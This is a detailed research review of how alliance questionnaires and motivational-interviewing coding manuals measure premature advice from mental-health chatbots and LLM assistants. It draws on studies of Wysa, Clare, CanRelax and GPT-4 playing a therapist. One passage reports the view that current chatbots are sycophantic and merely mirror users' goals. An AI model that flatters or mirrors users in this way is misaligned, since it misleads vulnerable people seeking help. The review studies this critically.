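Fewer than 2% of the 67,215 new users Wysa invited ended up in the sample. The app also asked the questions itself, inside the chat, and people may find it hard to criticize even software directly. Some of the researchers worked for the company. The researchers report in their abstract that alliance scores improved from 3.64 to 3.75 over three days, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only 226 people answered twice.

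At the time, Wysa used AI to interpret messages, but its staff had written the replies in advance. Therabot generates its replies, yet it scored about the same. The users and settings differed, so this is not a fair comparison of the technologies, but the similar scores suggest that the measure may be insensitive to large differences in what a chatbot can do.

Clare's early score shows that a "strong" alliance may require little contact. To be included, users only had to complete an introductory call of about three to six minutes and answer the questionnaire a few days later. Lonelier users reported a stronger alliance (r = 0.25), as did those with more anxiety and depression (r = 0.37). These users may have benefited more from Clare, and they may also have been readier to see it as a friend.

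The follow-up data make the early score look even less informative. Of the 348 users, 53 met the criteria for the four-week analysis and 21 for the eight-week analysis, which required people to keep using Clare and answering questionnaires. The 53 had given an average alliance rating of only 3.20 at the start. Since the whole group averaged 3.76, the other 295 must have averaged about 3.86, so the people who soon dropped out had rated the alliance higher than those who stayed. Among the 53, those who sent more messages tended to report a weaker alliance (correlations between −0.28 and −0.36). If the score measured a relationship that keeps people working, one would expect higher ratings from people who stayed and people who sent more messages, although a satisfied user might get what they need in a week and leave.

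Pat has the highest score but is the hardest case to interpret. The parents, in Argentina and Paraguay, were also attending live online groups led by therapists, who assigned weekly exercises with Pat and discussed them at the next meeting. By week 4, parents had exchanged an average of 383 messages with Pat, far more than Clare's users ever did. Mostovoy and colleagues accept that the therapists may have raised the ratings. They also suggest that people and AI together may create a stronger alliance than either would alone, but the study could not show this because every parent had both.

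The published record may also have gaps, since 12 of the 14 studies that Im and Woo reviewed did not report the alliance. None of the systems in the table is a general-purpose assistant. A person who opens a therapy app has more or less accepted that the conversation will be about their mental health. Someone who tells ChatGPT about an exam may want a study plan, sympathy or a draft message to their parents, so there is less agreement about goals at the start. The closest evidence on general-purpose assistants is the Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues, but it is unclear what its alliance questionnaire measured.

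### Replacing the word "therapist"

The usual way to adapt the WAI-SR is to replace "therapist" with the chatbot's name. This substitution affects the three parts of the questionnaire differently.

The task statements transfer best to a chatbot, because a user can judge whether a breathing exercise or a study timetable is helping, whoever suggested it. The goal statements assume that the chatbot can hold a goal of its own or decline the user's. If it adopts whatever goal the user proposes, "we agree" may mean only that it did not object.

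The bond statements ask whether the chatbot likes, respects, appreciates and cares about the user. One Wysa user thanked the chatbot for going out of its way to help despite having no emotions. That user could reasonably rate "Wysa likes me" as 1, because software can't like anyone, or as 5, because Wysa acts as if it likes them. So two users with identical experiences might give very different scores. Schäfer and colleagues (2025) themselves doubt whether "bond" keeps its meaning when one party isn't human.

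Some questionnaires change more than a name. The Working Alliance Inventory for Internet Interventions (WAI-I) rewords the 12 statements for online programmes, but its designers intended it for programmes with human guidance. The digital Working Alliance Inventory (D-WAI) has six items for use with apps. The mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM) adapts a different alliance questionnaire and has 25 items, rated from 1 to 7, on the bond, partnership, confidence, openness and the client's initiative. Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, prefer the mARM because its designers removed items that didn't suit an app and wrote new ones.

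A better-adapted questionnaire doesn't necessarily produce a different result. The 21 people who stayed with Clare for eight weeks gave it 3.34 out of 5 on the WAI-SR and 4.96 out of 7 on the mARM, both just below the thresholds that Schäfer and colleagues use for a strong alliance. The mARM covers five topics but has no item about the order of questions and advice, so an assistant could probably score well on it while offering solutions too soon.

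### CanRelax: a warm coach and a lukewarm task score

An alliance score that predicts later improvement deserves more attention than one that only shows users are pleased. In *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) tested whether alliance predicts improvement in users of CanRelax, an app that teaches relaxation and mindfulness to people with cancer. Lumy, a chatbot that follows rules and does not use a language model, coaches them once a week. To create a bond, its designers had it use people's nicknames, celebrate their progress and respond with sympathy. Every two weeks, users choose how many exercises to aim for.

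The analysis covered 117 people, 98 of them women. They filled in the WAI-I in week 4 and a questionnaire on anxiety and depression in week 10. The statements about the bond referred to Lumy, while those about tasks and goals referred to the app, so a total score combines people's views of two different things.

| | Average score, week 4 | Partial correlation with distress, week 10 | 95% interval |
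|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 4.04 | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.09 |
| Goal | 3.46 | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Task | 2.79 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Total | 3.43 | −0.18 | −0.35 to 0.00 |

A partial correlation shows the relationship that remains between two measures after allowing for others. Here it allows for people's distress at the start, their sex and age, and how much they expected the app to help. A negative figure means people with higher alliance scores were less distressed later.

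People liked Lumy, but they were unsure about the exercises. The average task score was below 3, the midpoint of the scale, although Schläpfer and colleagues describe the scores overall as showing a good alliance. Only the task and goal scores were reliably associated with lower distress. The association is small, since a correlation of −0.20 accounts for about 4% of the remaining variation.

The bond may matter more than these figures suggest. At least a quarter of the users gave Lumy the maximum on every bond statement. With so many users at the top, the scale can't distinguish a fairly strong bond from a very strong one, and correlations shrink. The study found no clear link for the bond, but the intervals for bond and task overlap heavily, so it doesn't show that the bond matters less than the task.

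The researchers also did not account for how much people had improved by week 4. Someone whose distress had already eased by then might have thought well of the exercises for that reason, and also have been less distressed in week 10. The analysis excluded 160 people who lacked follow-up data, and those who found the app useless were probably more likely to be among them.

An assistant's developer could still learn from CanRelax that a friendly manner can produce a high bond score even when users doubt that the work itself is useful. Something similar may happen with human therapists, since *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2016), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found that alliance ratings tend to be higher when a therapist seems more empathic. The sympathetic first line of reply A could therefore raise its bond score without making the five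 tips more suitable.

### A trial that misled people about the source

If alliance scores depend on imagining a caring person, the scores should fall when people think they are dealing with a machine. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) tested this in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* by misleading some participants.

The researchers randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Four groups took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy and received written feedback on their homework about once a week. These groups covered every combination of who wrote the feedback (a person or an AI) and who participants were told had written it. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was put on a waiting list. OpenAI models wrote the AI feedback, and a psychologist checked each message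 before it was sent but never changed one. Participants rated the alliance every week on a six-item questionnaire based on the WAI-SR.

Neither the actual source of the feedback nor the stated source had a detectable effect on the alliance. People who were told their feedback came from an AI rated the alliance 0.65 points lower than those who were told it came from a person, with a 95% interval from 2.86 lower to 1.57 higher. The stated source also had no detectable effect on social anxiety. People whose feedback actually came from an AI ended 1.15 points worse on a 68-point anxiety scale than people whose feedback came from a person, but the interval ran from 3.62 points better to 5.91 worse. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI "non-inferior" only if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points, which they couldn't.

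Before the course began, however, about three-quarters of applicants had rated the treatment as more credible when they imagined a human giving the feedback.

The deception worked only partly. At the end, participants rated the source from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Those told it was human averaged 46.5, so they were unsure on average, and those told it was AI averaged 26.5. The consent form had warned everyone that the researchers might mislead them, which probably added to their doubt. A belief this weak may have no effect on alliance scores even if a firm belief would.

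The trial also stopped early, with 263 of a planned 480 people, and only 96 of the 176 who received feedback completed the final anxiety questionnaire. People with feedback did no better than people without it, though that comparison was small too. If the feedback made little difference to anyone's anxiety, its source probably couldn't make much difference either. All four groups worked through the same nine modules, and participants' alliance ratings may partly have reflected what they thought of the course.

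One exploratory result is a reason to take the scores seriously. Among 86 people with complete data, a stronger alliance in one phase of treatment predicted lower anxiety in the next, while anxiety did not predict the later alliance. We would expect this order if the alliance helps people improve. But the effect was small, and Hlynsson and colleagues say the result (p = 0.037) would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

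### Alliance, satisfaction or projection?

People who accept digital alliance scores can argue that an alliance is mostly a matter of how the work seems to the client. The exam user needs a goal they care about and a plan they think will serve it, and an assistant can help with both. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether the assistant "endorses" anything. The deception trial fits this view because the ratings barely changed with the real or stated source. The pattern of answers fits it too. People who were only expressing a general liking for a product would presumably rate everything about equally, but Wysa's users gave 4.40 for mutual respect and 2.92 for being clearer about how to change, and CanRelax's users distinguished Lumy from the exercises.

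Cadena and colleagues think that researchers should not yet use alliance scales on chatbots. They argue that progress in therapy depends on the therapist's ability to challenge the client and repair any damage this does to their relationship. In their view, current chatbots are sycophantic and therefore avoid challenging users. They interpret a chatbot's apparent agreement on goals as only "goal mirroring" and its apparent agreement on tasks as compliance. They propose sorting human–AI relationships into three levels (informational, supportive and transformational) and using alliance questionnaires only at the transformational level, where a system challenges the user and repairs ruptures. They think no current system has reached that level.

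They are right to worry about mirroring, because the WAI-SR can't detect it. An assistant that enthusiastically adopted the wrong goal would score well on "we agree on what matters for me to work on". But their requirement seems too strict. If the exam user writes "help me pass next time" and gets a sensible timetable, the two share a goal and a task without having to argue first. Researchers don't hold human therapists to this standard. Many of the studies in the 2018 meta-analysis measured alliance early in treatment, and a high rating counted whether or not the therapist had challenged anyone yet.

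A simpler possibility is that users are reporting satisfaction, or projecting human qualities onto software. This would fit the close correlation between the WAI-SR and satisfaction, the high scores after one short call with Clare, and the higher scores from lonely users. In CanRelax, people who expected more from the app at the start also reported a stronger alliance in week 4. Schäfer and colleagues (2026) list expectations, satisfaction and the tendency to see human traits in machines as possible explanations for Clare's scores. Most of these explanations also apply to human therapists, whose clients can be lonely, hopeful or easily pleased too. But a human therapist can like a client, so a high bond score for a therapist could be accurate.

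The bond score probably deserves less trust than the task and goal scores. It is the most open to projection, and in CanRelax it had no clear link to later distress. Users can judge tasks and goals for themselves, and those scores weakly predicted distress. This is a problem for measuring premature advice, because a user who likes tips will rate reply A well on tasks and goals.

Researchers could find out how serious the problem is by randomly assigning people to an assistant that asks questions before advising or to one that advises at once, and then comparing the three scores. None of the chatbot studies here varied the timing of the advice.

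## How do coded process measures register premature advice?

A user who likes tips may not notice that advice came too soon, but an observer with the transcript can check what the assistant asked before giving any. The standard manual for observers of motivational interviewing sessions is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). It treats unrequested advice as a fault, which no alliance questionnaire does. However, a MITI score depends mostly on how the helper words the advice and how many turns contain it, and hardly at all on when the advice comes.

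### The four overall ratings

In *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015) ask raters to listen to a random 20-minute segment of a session, give it four overall ratings and count certain things the clinician says. Before they start, raters must know the session's change goal, which is the change in behaviour the conversation is supposed to bring about, such as drinking less.

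The overall ratings run from 1 to 5. Raters start at 3 and move up or down.

| Rating | A session rated 1 | A session rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | The clinician acts as the expert most of the time | The client's contributions substantially shape the session |
| Empathy | The clinician pays little or no attention to the client's perspective | The clinician grasps even what the client means but has not said |
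| Cultivating change talk | The clinician ignores what the client says in favour of changing | The clinician works consistently to strengthen it |
| Softening sustain talk | The clinician draws out arguments against changing | The clinician works consistently to weaken them |

The Partnership rating is the most relevant to premature advice. According to Moyers and colleagues, signs of a score of 1 include the clinician laying out the plan of action and often showing the righting reflex. At a score of 3, the reflex should be largely absent. A clinician can give advice and still earn a 5 by adjusting it to what the client says.

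Empathy is defined more narrowly here than in everyday speech, and excludes sympathy, warmth and support. Reply A's sympathetic first line therefore adds little to its empathy score, though it could raise its bond score on an alliance questionnaire.

### Information, persuasion and permission

To count behaviours, raters divide what the clinician says into utterances, each one complete thought. They can label an utterance as a question, a simple or complex reflection, giving information, persuading, persuading with permission, or confronting. Three other labels cover approved behaviours: affirming the client's strengths, seeking collaboration and emphasizing autonomy. Some utterances, such as greetings, get no label.

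Small changes in wording can change how advice is coded. In one of the manual's examples, a clinician who calls cardiac rehabilitation the best choice for most people in the client's situation is giving information. Calling it the best choice "for you" is persuading. Adding "What do you think about this as an option?" makes it persuading with permission, and also counts as seeking collaboration. The same rules would apply to one of the tips in reply A.

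| What the assistant writes | Label |
|---|---|
| "Many people pass after working with a tutor." | giving information |
| "Find a tutor." | persuading |
| "A tutor might help, but you know best whether that would suit you." | persuading with permission |
| "Would you like some ideas about studying?" | seeking collaboration |

A clinician has permission to give advice if the client asks for an opinion, if the clinician asks to give one, or if the clinician words the advice so that the client is free to ignore it. The third condition is much looser than the usual meaning of permission, because the client need not have asked for or agreed to anything. Permission can also come shortly after the advice, and it can cover several minutes of conversation.

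Raters also resolve doubtful cases in the clinician's favour. A rater who can't decide between persuading and giving information chooses giving information. If one utterance contains persuasion both with and without permission, the rater records only the persuasion with permission. Moyers and colleagues wanted a fairly high bar for the persuading label, so counts of persuading will probably understate how much unrequested advice a session contained.

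The partnership rating is meant to capture some of what the labels miss. Raters can lower it when a clinician asks permission insincerely, doesn't wait for an answer, or gets permission to discuss a topic and then talks about it for several minutes.

### Formulas and thresholds

Raters combine the ratings and counts into six summary scores.

| Score | Formula | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | (partnership + empathy) / 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
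| Technical | (cultivating change talk + softening sustain talk) / 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Share of complex reflections | complex reflections / all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | all reflections / questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| MI-adherent total | seeking collaboration + affirming + emphasizing autonomy | none | none |
| MI-non-adherent total | persuading + confronting | none | none |

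Persuading with permission and giving information do not enter any of the formulas, so they count neither for nor against the clinician.

The thresholds come from expert opinion, although Moyers and colleagues thought there was enough evidence to keep the two reflection thresholds from earlier versions. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a later review of MI in veterinary practice, also attributes the thresholds to expert consensus rather than empirical research. The two totals have no threshold because there were no data to base one on, so a session can't fail on the number of unrequested tips alone.

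*Increasing Older Adult Involvement in Geriatric Assessment* reports on 11 recorded consultations. The professionals persuaded without permission an average of 5.1 times per consultation, and one did so 13 times. Yet eight consultations reached the "fair" threshold for the relational score, and ten reached it for the technical score. Only one reached all four thresholds, mainly because the professionals used few complex reflections.

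### Coding replies A and B

The table applies the manual's rules to the two replies to "I failed my licensing exam again. I can't face telling my parents."

| Reply | Utterance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | "I'm so sorry, that must be really hard" | none |
| A | Ask for a breakdown of the score | persuading |
| A | Draw up a study timetable | persuading, already counted |
| A | Find a tutor | persuading, already counted |
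| A | Sit timed practice papers | persuading, already counted |
| A | Pick a calm moment to tell the family | persuading, already counted |
| B | "It sounds as if telling them feels worse than the result itself." | complex reflection |
| B | "What do you expect them to say?" | question |

Raters count each label only once per turn, so the five tips add up to one instance of persuading.

The first line of reply A gets no label because the manual doesn't code general statements of support, such as "I know it's really hard to stop smoking". A rater could reasonably call "that must be really hard" a simple reflection instead, since "You are pretty discouraged about this" counts as one.

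Reply B's first sentence is a complex reflection because it compares the two troubles, which the user never did. Even a small addition can make a reflection complex. In *MI Training Video- the Rounder*, a coded transcript of a training session published by CASAA, the University of New Mexico's addiction research centre, the counsellor tells a reluctant client, "I'm hearing you loud and clear", and says that being there isn't a high priority for the client. This counts as complex because "loud and clear" adds intensity.

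| Score | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection-to-question ratio | undefined (0 to 0) | 1:1, fair |
| Share of complex reflections | undefined (no reflections) | 100%, good |
| MI-adherent total | 0 | 0 |
| MI-non-adherent total | 1 | 0 |

Reply B scores only slightly better than reply A. Reply B earns no MI-adherent credit because "What do you expect them to say?" is an ordinary question, not an offer to share control of the conversation. The only mark against reply A is one instance of persuading.

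The overall ratings are harder to apply to a single reply, because Moyers and colleagues suggest using only the counts for sessions of two to five minutes, and a reply is shorter than that. If a rater gave overall ratings anyway, reply A might get 1 for partnership and 2 for empathy, which average to a relational score of 1.5. Reply B might get 3 and 4, for a score of 3.5, which just reaches "fair".

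The technical score could easily rank the replies the other way round. If the change goal is telling the parents, "I can't face telling my parents" is sustain talk. Reply B repeats the idea and asks for more, which lowers its rating for softening sustain talk. Reply A ignores it, and the manual describes a 4 as avoiding the client's reasons for not changing. A rater could plausibly give reply A a 1 for cultivating change talk and a 4 for softening sustain talk, and reply B a 2 for each, averaging 2.5 for reply A and 2.0 for reply B.

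Moyers and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. The counsellor in the Rounder session builds a partnership by acknowledging sustain talk for the first 12 responses, and softens it later. Raters are supposed to judge the session as a whole. The technical score is a poor guide to a single reply, because a single reply has no later part that could make up for its start.

### Sympathy, five tips and a question in one reply

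Counting each label once per turn makes sense for therapists, who usually do one or two things before the client speaks again. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an addiction psychiatrist's turns in 34 recorded sessions with three language models' replies to the same clients. The psychiatrist's median turn was 7 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 27 to 46.

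A longer turn has room for more labels, which can inflate an assistant's score. Jha and colleagues point out that "yeah" is sometimes the more natural and helpful response but adds nothing to the score, while a complex reflection in the same place raises it. Under the once-per-turn rule, the score also doesn't reflect how much advice a long reply contains, as some variations on reply A show.

| Reply to the exam user | Labels | MI-adherent total | MI-non-adherent total |
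|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | persuading | 0 | 1 |
| The same five tips, one per turn | persuading × 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reply A, ending "What do you think of these?" | persuading with permission, seeking collaboration | 1 | 0 |
| Reply B's reflection, then the five tips, then reply B's question | complex reflection, persuading, question | 0 | 1 |

The same five tips can score 1 or 5 depending on how the assistant divides them up, and a reply with twenty tips would also score 1. A short closing question can remove the fault and earn a credit, even though the user still gets five tips before the assistant knows anything. A careful rater may refuse the credit, because Moyers and colleagues warn that a rote "what do you think of that?" may not deserve it. But an assistant could vary the wording enough to make the question look sincere.

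The last reply in the table is probably the most worrying. Its reflection-to-question ratio is 1:1 and all of its reflections are complex, so it meets both reflection thresholds, as reply B does.

Researchers could fix part of this by counting every suggestion separately, as advice density does, but then they could not compare the totals with those from human sessions coded in the standard way.

### Conversations with no behaviour to change

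The MITI requires the change goal to be a behaviour. Moyers and colleagues advise against using it when the goal is to make a decision, because change talk would then consist of statements about deciding, such as "Settling this would be such a relief". They also exclude vague goals, such as becoming a better person, because raters can't agree on what counts as change talk. The manual is also of limited use when the clinician doesn't want to steer the client towards a particular goal.

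These exclusions rule out many conversations with assistants. Someone who is lonely or grieving may not want to change any behaviour, and someone wondering whether to leave a partner has a decision to make. The exam user has two possible behavioural goals, retaking the exam or telling the parents, but hasn't chosen one. If the rater chooses, the choice can change the score. If the goal is retaking the exam, "I can't face telling my parents" no longer counts as sustain talk, and exploring it doesn't lower reply B's score.

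Moyers and colleagues think that the manual's partnership and empathy ratings, and most of its counts, can give useful information even about conversations that don't steer the client toward a goal. These are probably the parts worth keeping for assistants, and they are also the ones on which reply B does better than reply A.

### How far trained raters agree

Studies usually report agreement between MITI raters as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions rather than differences between raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and those above 0.75 are good.

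*MITI 4.2.1 hindamissüsteemi rakendatavus ja hindajatevaheline kooskõla simuleeritud tingimustes* (Saunoris, 2025), an Estonian master's thesis, reports how closely four trained raters agreed when coding 14 interviews in which medical students counselled people trained to play patients. The published figures are for the average of all four raters' scores, which is more reliable than any one rater's, so the table adds an estimate for a single rater, calculated from those figures with the standard formula. The last column comes from *Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention*, in which two raters coded weight-loss consultations with an older version of the MITI.

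| Measure | Estonia, average of four raters | Estonia, one rater (estimate) | Camden, average of two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.37 (as "collaboration") |
| Empathy | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Cultivating change talk | 0.84 | 0.57 | not comparable |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.80 | 0.50 | not comparable |
| Giving information | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Persuading with permission | 0.81 | 0.51 | not given |
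| Questions | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.65 closed, 0.53 open |
| Simple reflections | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Complex reflections | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| MI-adherent total | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| MI-non-adherent total | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.37 |

In Estonia, raters agreed most on questions and the non-adherent total, and least on complex reflections and empathy. This is roughly what one would expect, since questions are easy to recognize, while raters have to judge how much meaning a reflection adds. A single rater's scores for empathy and complex reflections would be fairly unreliable, and both measures help distinguish reply B from reply A.

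The two studies' results for the non-adherent total, which includes unrequested advice, differ sharply. In Camden, one rater counted an average of 8.2 non-adherent acts per consultation and the other counted 4.8. The ICC was 0.37, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.74, so the true value is very uncertain. The older version also defined some labels differently.

The Estonian figure of 0.97 may also overstate how well the raters agreed. Saunoris found that some behaviours were so rare that most interviews scored near zero, so the thesis combined the rarer labels into the two totals. If a few interviews contain many non-adherent acts and the rest contain almost none, raters can get a high ICC just by agreeing on which interviews contain many. Because it combined the labels, the thesis gives no separate figure for persuading, the label most relevant to premature advice.

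Jha and colleagues also had few non-adherent acts in most of their transcripts, so they tested their two raters' agreement on a set that included 15 transcripts in which a model deliberately played a directive therapist. Agreement was good to excellent except on rare labels such as seeking collaboration.

An ICC also compares totals, so two raters who each find five instances of persuading count as agreeing perfectly even if they marked different sentences. A stricter test is whether they gave the same label at the same moment. Mangold International's *Assessing Motivational Interviewing 2.0*, a 2014 conference presentation, compared the two approaches on 14 sessions and found that kappa, calculated moment by moment, estimated lower agreement than the ICC. Moment-by-moment agreement is needed to establish whether advice came before or after a question.

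### Putting the order back

An assistant that asks three questions and then recommends a tutor gets the same MITI counts as one that recommends a tutor and then asks the same three questions. Feng's students, however, rated advice higher when it came after questions.

The MITI is a shortened form of the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), which dates to 1997 according to *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) Version 2.1* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008). Unlike the MISC, the MITI leaves out what the client says about changing (CASAA, *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*). Martin, Moyers and colleagues designed the MI-SCOPE to record the sequence of exchanges between therapist and client (*Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE) Coder's Manual*). *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code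 (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, later combined features of the MISC and the MI-SCOPE.

When both speakers' turns are labelled in order, researchers can calculate how often one kind of turn follows another. If clients take 200 turns across a set of sessions, for example, they might argue against changing in 40 of them, or 20%. If 30 of the 200 turns come right after the therapist tries to persuade, and clients argue against changing in 12 of those 30, or 40%, such arguments are twice as common after persuasion as overall. Researchers can also calculate whether therapists try to persuade more often after a client argues against changing. Patterson and Forgatch's link between teaching and resistance is a result of this kind.

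This method shows how people react to advice. To tell whether advice was premature, a rater has to look at what came before it, possibly over many turns. Two simple measures would take those earlier turns into account.

The first-advice turn is the number of the assistant turn that contains the first actionable suggestion, however it is worded. Prior inquiry is the number of the assistant's questions the user answered before that turn. A question in the same reply as the advice doesn't count, because the answer comes too late to affect it.

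| Conversation | First-advice turn | Prior inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1 | 0 |
| Reply A with a question at the end | 1 | 0 |
| Reply B. The user says their father will shout and asks how to handle it. The assistant makes a suggestion. | 2 | 1 |
| The assistant asks one question about studying in each of three turns. The user answers them and mentions having a tutor. The assistant recommends finding a tutor. | 4 | 3 |
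| The user describes both exam attempts, the tutor and the parents in 400 words and asks for advice. The assistant gives it. | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the MITI totals, these measures don't improve when the assistant adds a polite question after the tips. Raters may also find them fairly easy to apply, since questions were among the behaviours the Estonian raters agreed on most. However, none of these studies tested whether raters agree on the first suggestion.

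The measures go wrong in the last two conversations. In one, the assistant gets the best numbers in the table by asking three routine questions, then gives advice the user doesn't need. In the other, the reply to the 400-word message gets the same numbers as reply A, even though the assistant may have had little left to ask. A rater would still have to record whether the user asked for advice and whether the advice fits what the user said. Counting only questions also ignores reflections, which can draw out just as much.

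Some conversations end before the assistant suggests anything. Researchers should keep these in the analysis and record them as, for example, "no advice by turn 6". Averaging only the conversations that contain advice could make an assistant that often gives none look hastier than it is.

### A scale that gives credit for solving problems

Cognitive therapists use a different standard, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck introduced in 1980. Raters score 11 aspects of a session from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66, and researchers often treat 40 as the threshold for a competent session. On several items, therapists earn points for structure, such as setting an agenda, having a strategy for change and assigning homework, so a therapist can gain points for proposing a study timetable.

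Reply A would still score badly, because it sets no agenda with the user and the scale also rates collaboration and "guided discovery", which means helping clients reach conclusions through questions instead of lecturing them. But if the user had written "help me pass next time", and the assistant had asked what went wrong, worked out a timetable with them and agreed on a day to start, the conversation could earn credit for its strategy and homework. Under the MITI, recommending the timetable would count as persuading with permission, which adds nothing to any summary score.

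## How often do assistants offer fixes before they understand?

An assistant given only a short, general instruction usually offers advice in its first reply to someone describing a personal trouble. In the largest recent test, 79% to 97% of such replies contained a recommendation, depending on the model. Yet in another 2026 study, ten models given a long prompt about motivational interviewing did none of the persuading or confronting that count against a helper under the MITI manual. The studies differed in the instructions given to the models, the people the models were compared with, and what counted as advice, so both results can be right.

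### GPT-4 as a therapist

The first large comparison, *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now old. The researchers built BOLT, a system that labels what a language model does when it plays a therapist. They told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to act as professional therapists practising motivational interviewing. The models either wrote the next reply in a transcript of a human therapist's session or held a whole conversation, of up to 20 turns, with a client played by GPT-4.

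BOLT identifies 13 behaviours. Six are reflections, on the client's needs, emotions, values, conflicts or strengths, or on the consequences of what they do. Three are questions, about experiences, perspectives or emotions. The last four are problem-solving, planning, normalizing (reassuring clients that their feelings make sense) and psychoeducation (teaching them about symptoms or treatment). One reply can show several of these. For comparison, Chiu and colleagues labelled 259 MI sessions from public videos the same way. Earlier researchers had rated 155 of those sessions as high-quality and 104 as low-quality.

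| Share of replies containing | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B | High-quality sessions | Low-quality sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | 57.8% | 49.2% | 45.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% | 30.5% |
| Planning | 57.1% | 42.6% | 44.6% | 36.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| Questions about experiences | 29.8% | 29.9% | 48.2% | 40.7% | 48.9% | 39.1% |
| Questions about emotions | 2.2% | 1.7% | 8.9% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
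| Reflections on emotions | 13.8% | 19.4% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| Reflections on strengths | 39.1% | 32.1% | 24.0% | 21.9% | 12.8% | 6.2% |

GPT-4's rate of problem-solving was 31.9 percentage points above that of the average human therapist, defined as the midpoint between the good and poor sessions. It was 27.3 points above the poor sessions alone, about three times the gap between good and poor human sessions. When clients had just shared a negative emotion, GPT-4 still offered problem-solving 18.1 points more often than the average therapist. It asked fewer questions than either group of therapists but reflected on emotions about as often as the good ones.

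Some of the excess comes from GPT-4's longer replies. The 13 rates add up to an average of 3.4 labels per reply for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the human therapists, so GPT-4 did more of most things. Problem-solving and planning together made up 34% of GPT-4's labels and 21% of the humans', which is a clear difference but a smaller one than the raw rates suggest. Length doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 asked fewer questions, since longer replies had more room for them.

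Chiu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 first offered planning 2.6 turns earlier than the average therapist, and problem-solving 0.5 turns earlier. GPT-4 may have planned earlier only because it planned more often, so the timing alone may not be evidence of prematurity. If planning were scattered at random, it would first appear after about two replies on average at GPT-4's rate of 57% of replies, and after about six at the human rate of 17%.

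A small change to the prompt had a large effect on some models. In a separate experiment, Chiu and colleagues added an instruction to focus less on offering possible solutions. GPT-4's rate of problem-solving fell from 47.6% to 26.5%, close to the human average, and Llama 2 70B's fell from 34.3% to 20.2%, but GPT-3.5's hardly changed (40.1% to 39.2%). A similar instruction to ask more about the client's experiences raised GPT-4's rate of such questions from 29.9% to 57.0%. So even in 2024, GPT-4 could offer fewer solutions and ask more questions, but it did not do so by default. Chiu and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is the reason.

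All these figures depend on a weak classifier. Two of the researchers labelled 283 therapist utterances by hand, and a GPT model then labelled the same utterances using definitions and examples. Its macro-F1 against the hand labels was 57.7%, compared with 14.1% for random labels. F1 falls when a classifier applies a label wrongly or misses one. Macro-F1 is the average over all 13 labels, so it doesn't show how well the classifier recognized problem-solving in particular. Random mistakes would mostly make differences between models and therapists harder to see, but mistakes that depend on writing style could create differences, for instance if the classifier labelled any tidy list as problem-solving.

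### Seven chatbots and 17 therapists

Human raters found a similar pattern in a much smaller study, *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*. Scholich, Barr and colleagues wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each. In one, a person's family and girlfriend are in conflict. In the other, a person describes depression and social anxiety and later mentions suicidal thoughts. The researchers sent the messages to seven chatbots in May 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.0 Pro and the companion app Replika. Seventeen licensed therapists also typed replies to the same messages. The messages did not change in response to the replies.

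| | Therapists | Chatbots | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 | U = 12.5, P = .003 |
| Requests for the person to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 | U = 9, P = .001 |
| Words | 392.5 | 1,414.9 | U = 10, P = .002 |
| Suggestions per 100 words | 0.76 | 0.52 | not tested |
| Requests per 100 words | 1.68 | 0.24 | not tested |

The first three rows are the published averages, and the last two come from dividing them. The U statistic compares every therapist with every chatbot, for 119 pairs. A value of 12.5 means the therapist made more suggestions than the chatbot in about one pair in ten, counting ties as half.

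The chatbots made about 2.2 suggestions for each request to say more, compared with about 0.5 for the therapists. This ratio doesn't depend on how much each wrote. The chatbots had a slightly lower advice density because they wrote 3.6 times as many words, but that measure is probably misleading. The raters coded whole messages, so a message with five tips may have counted as one suggestion, and adding sympathy to a reply doesn't make its advice less premature.

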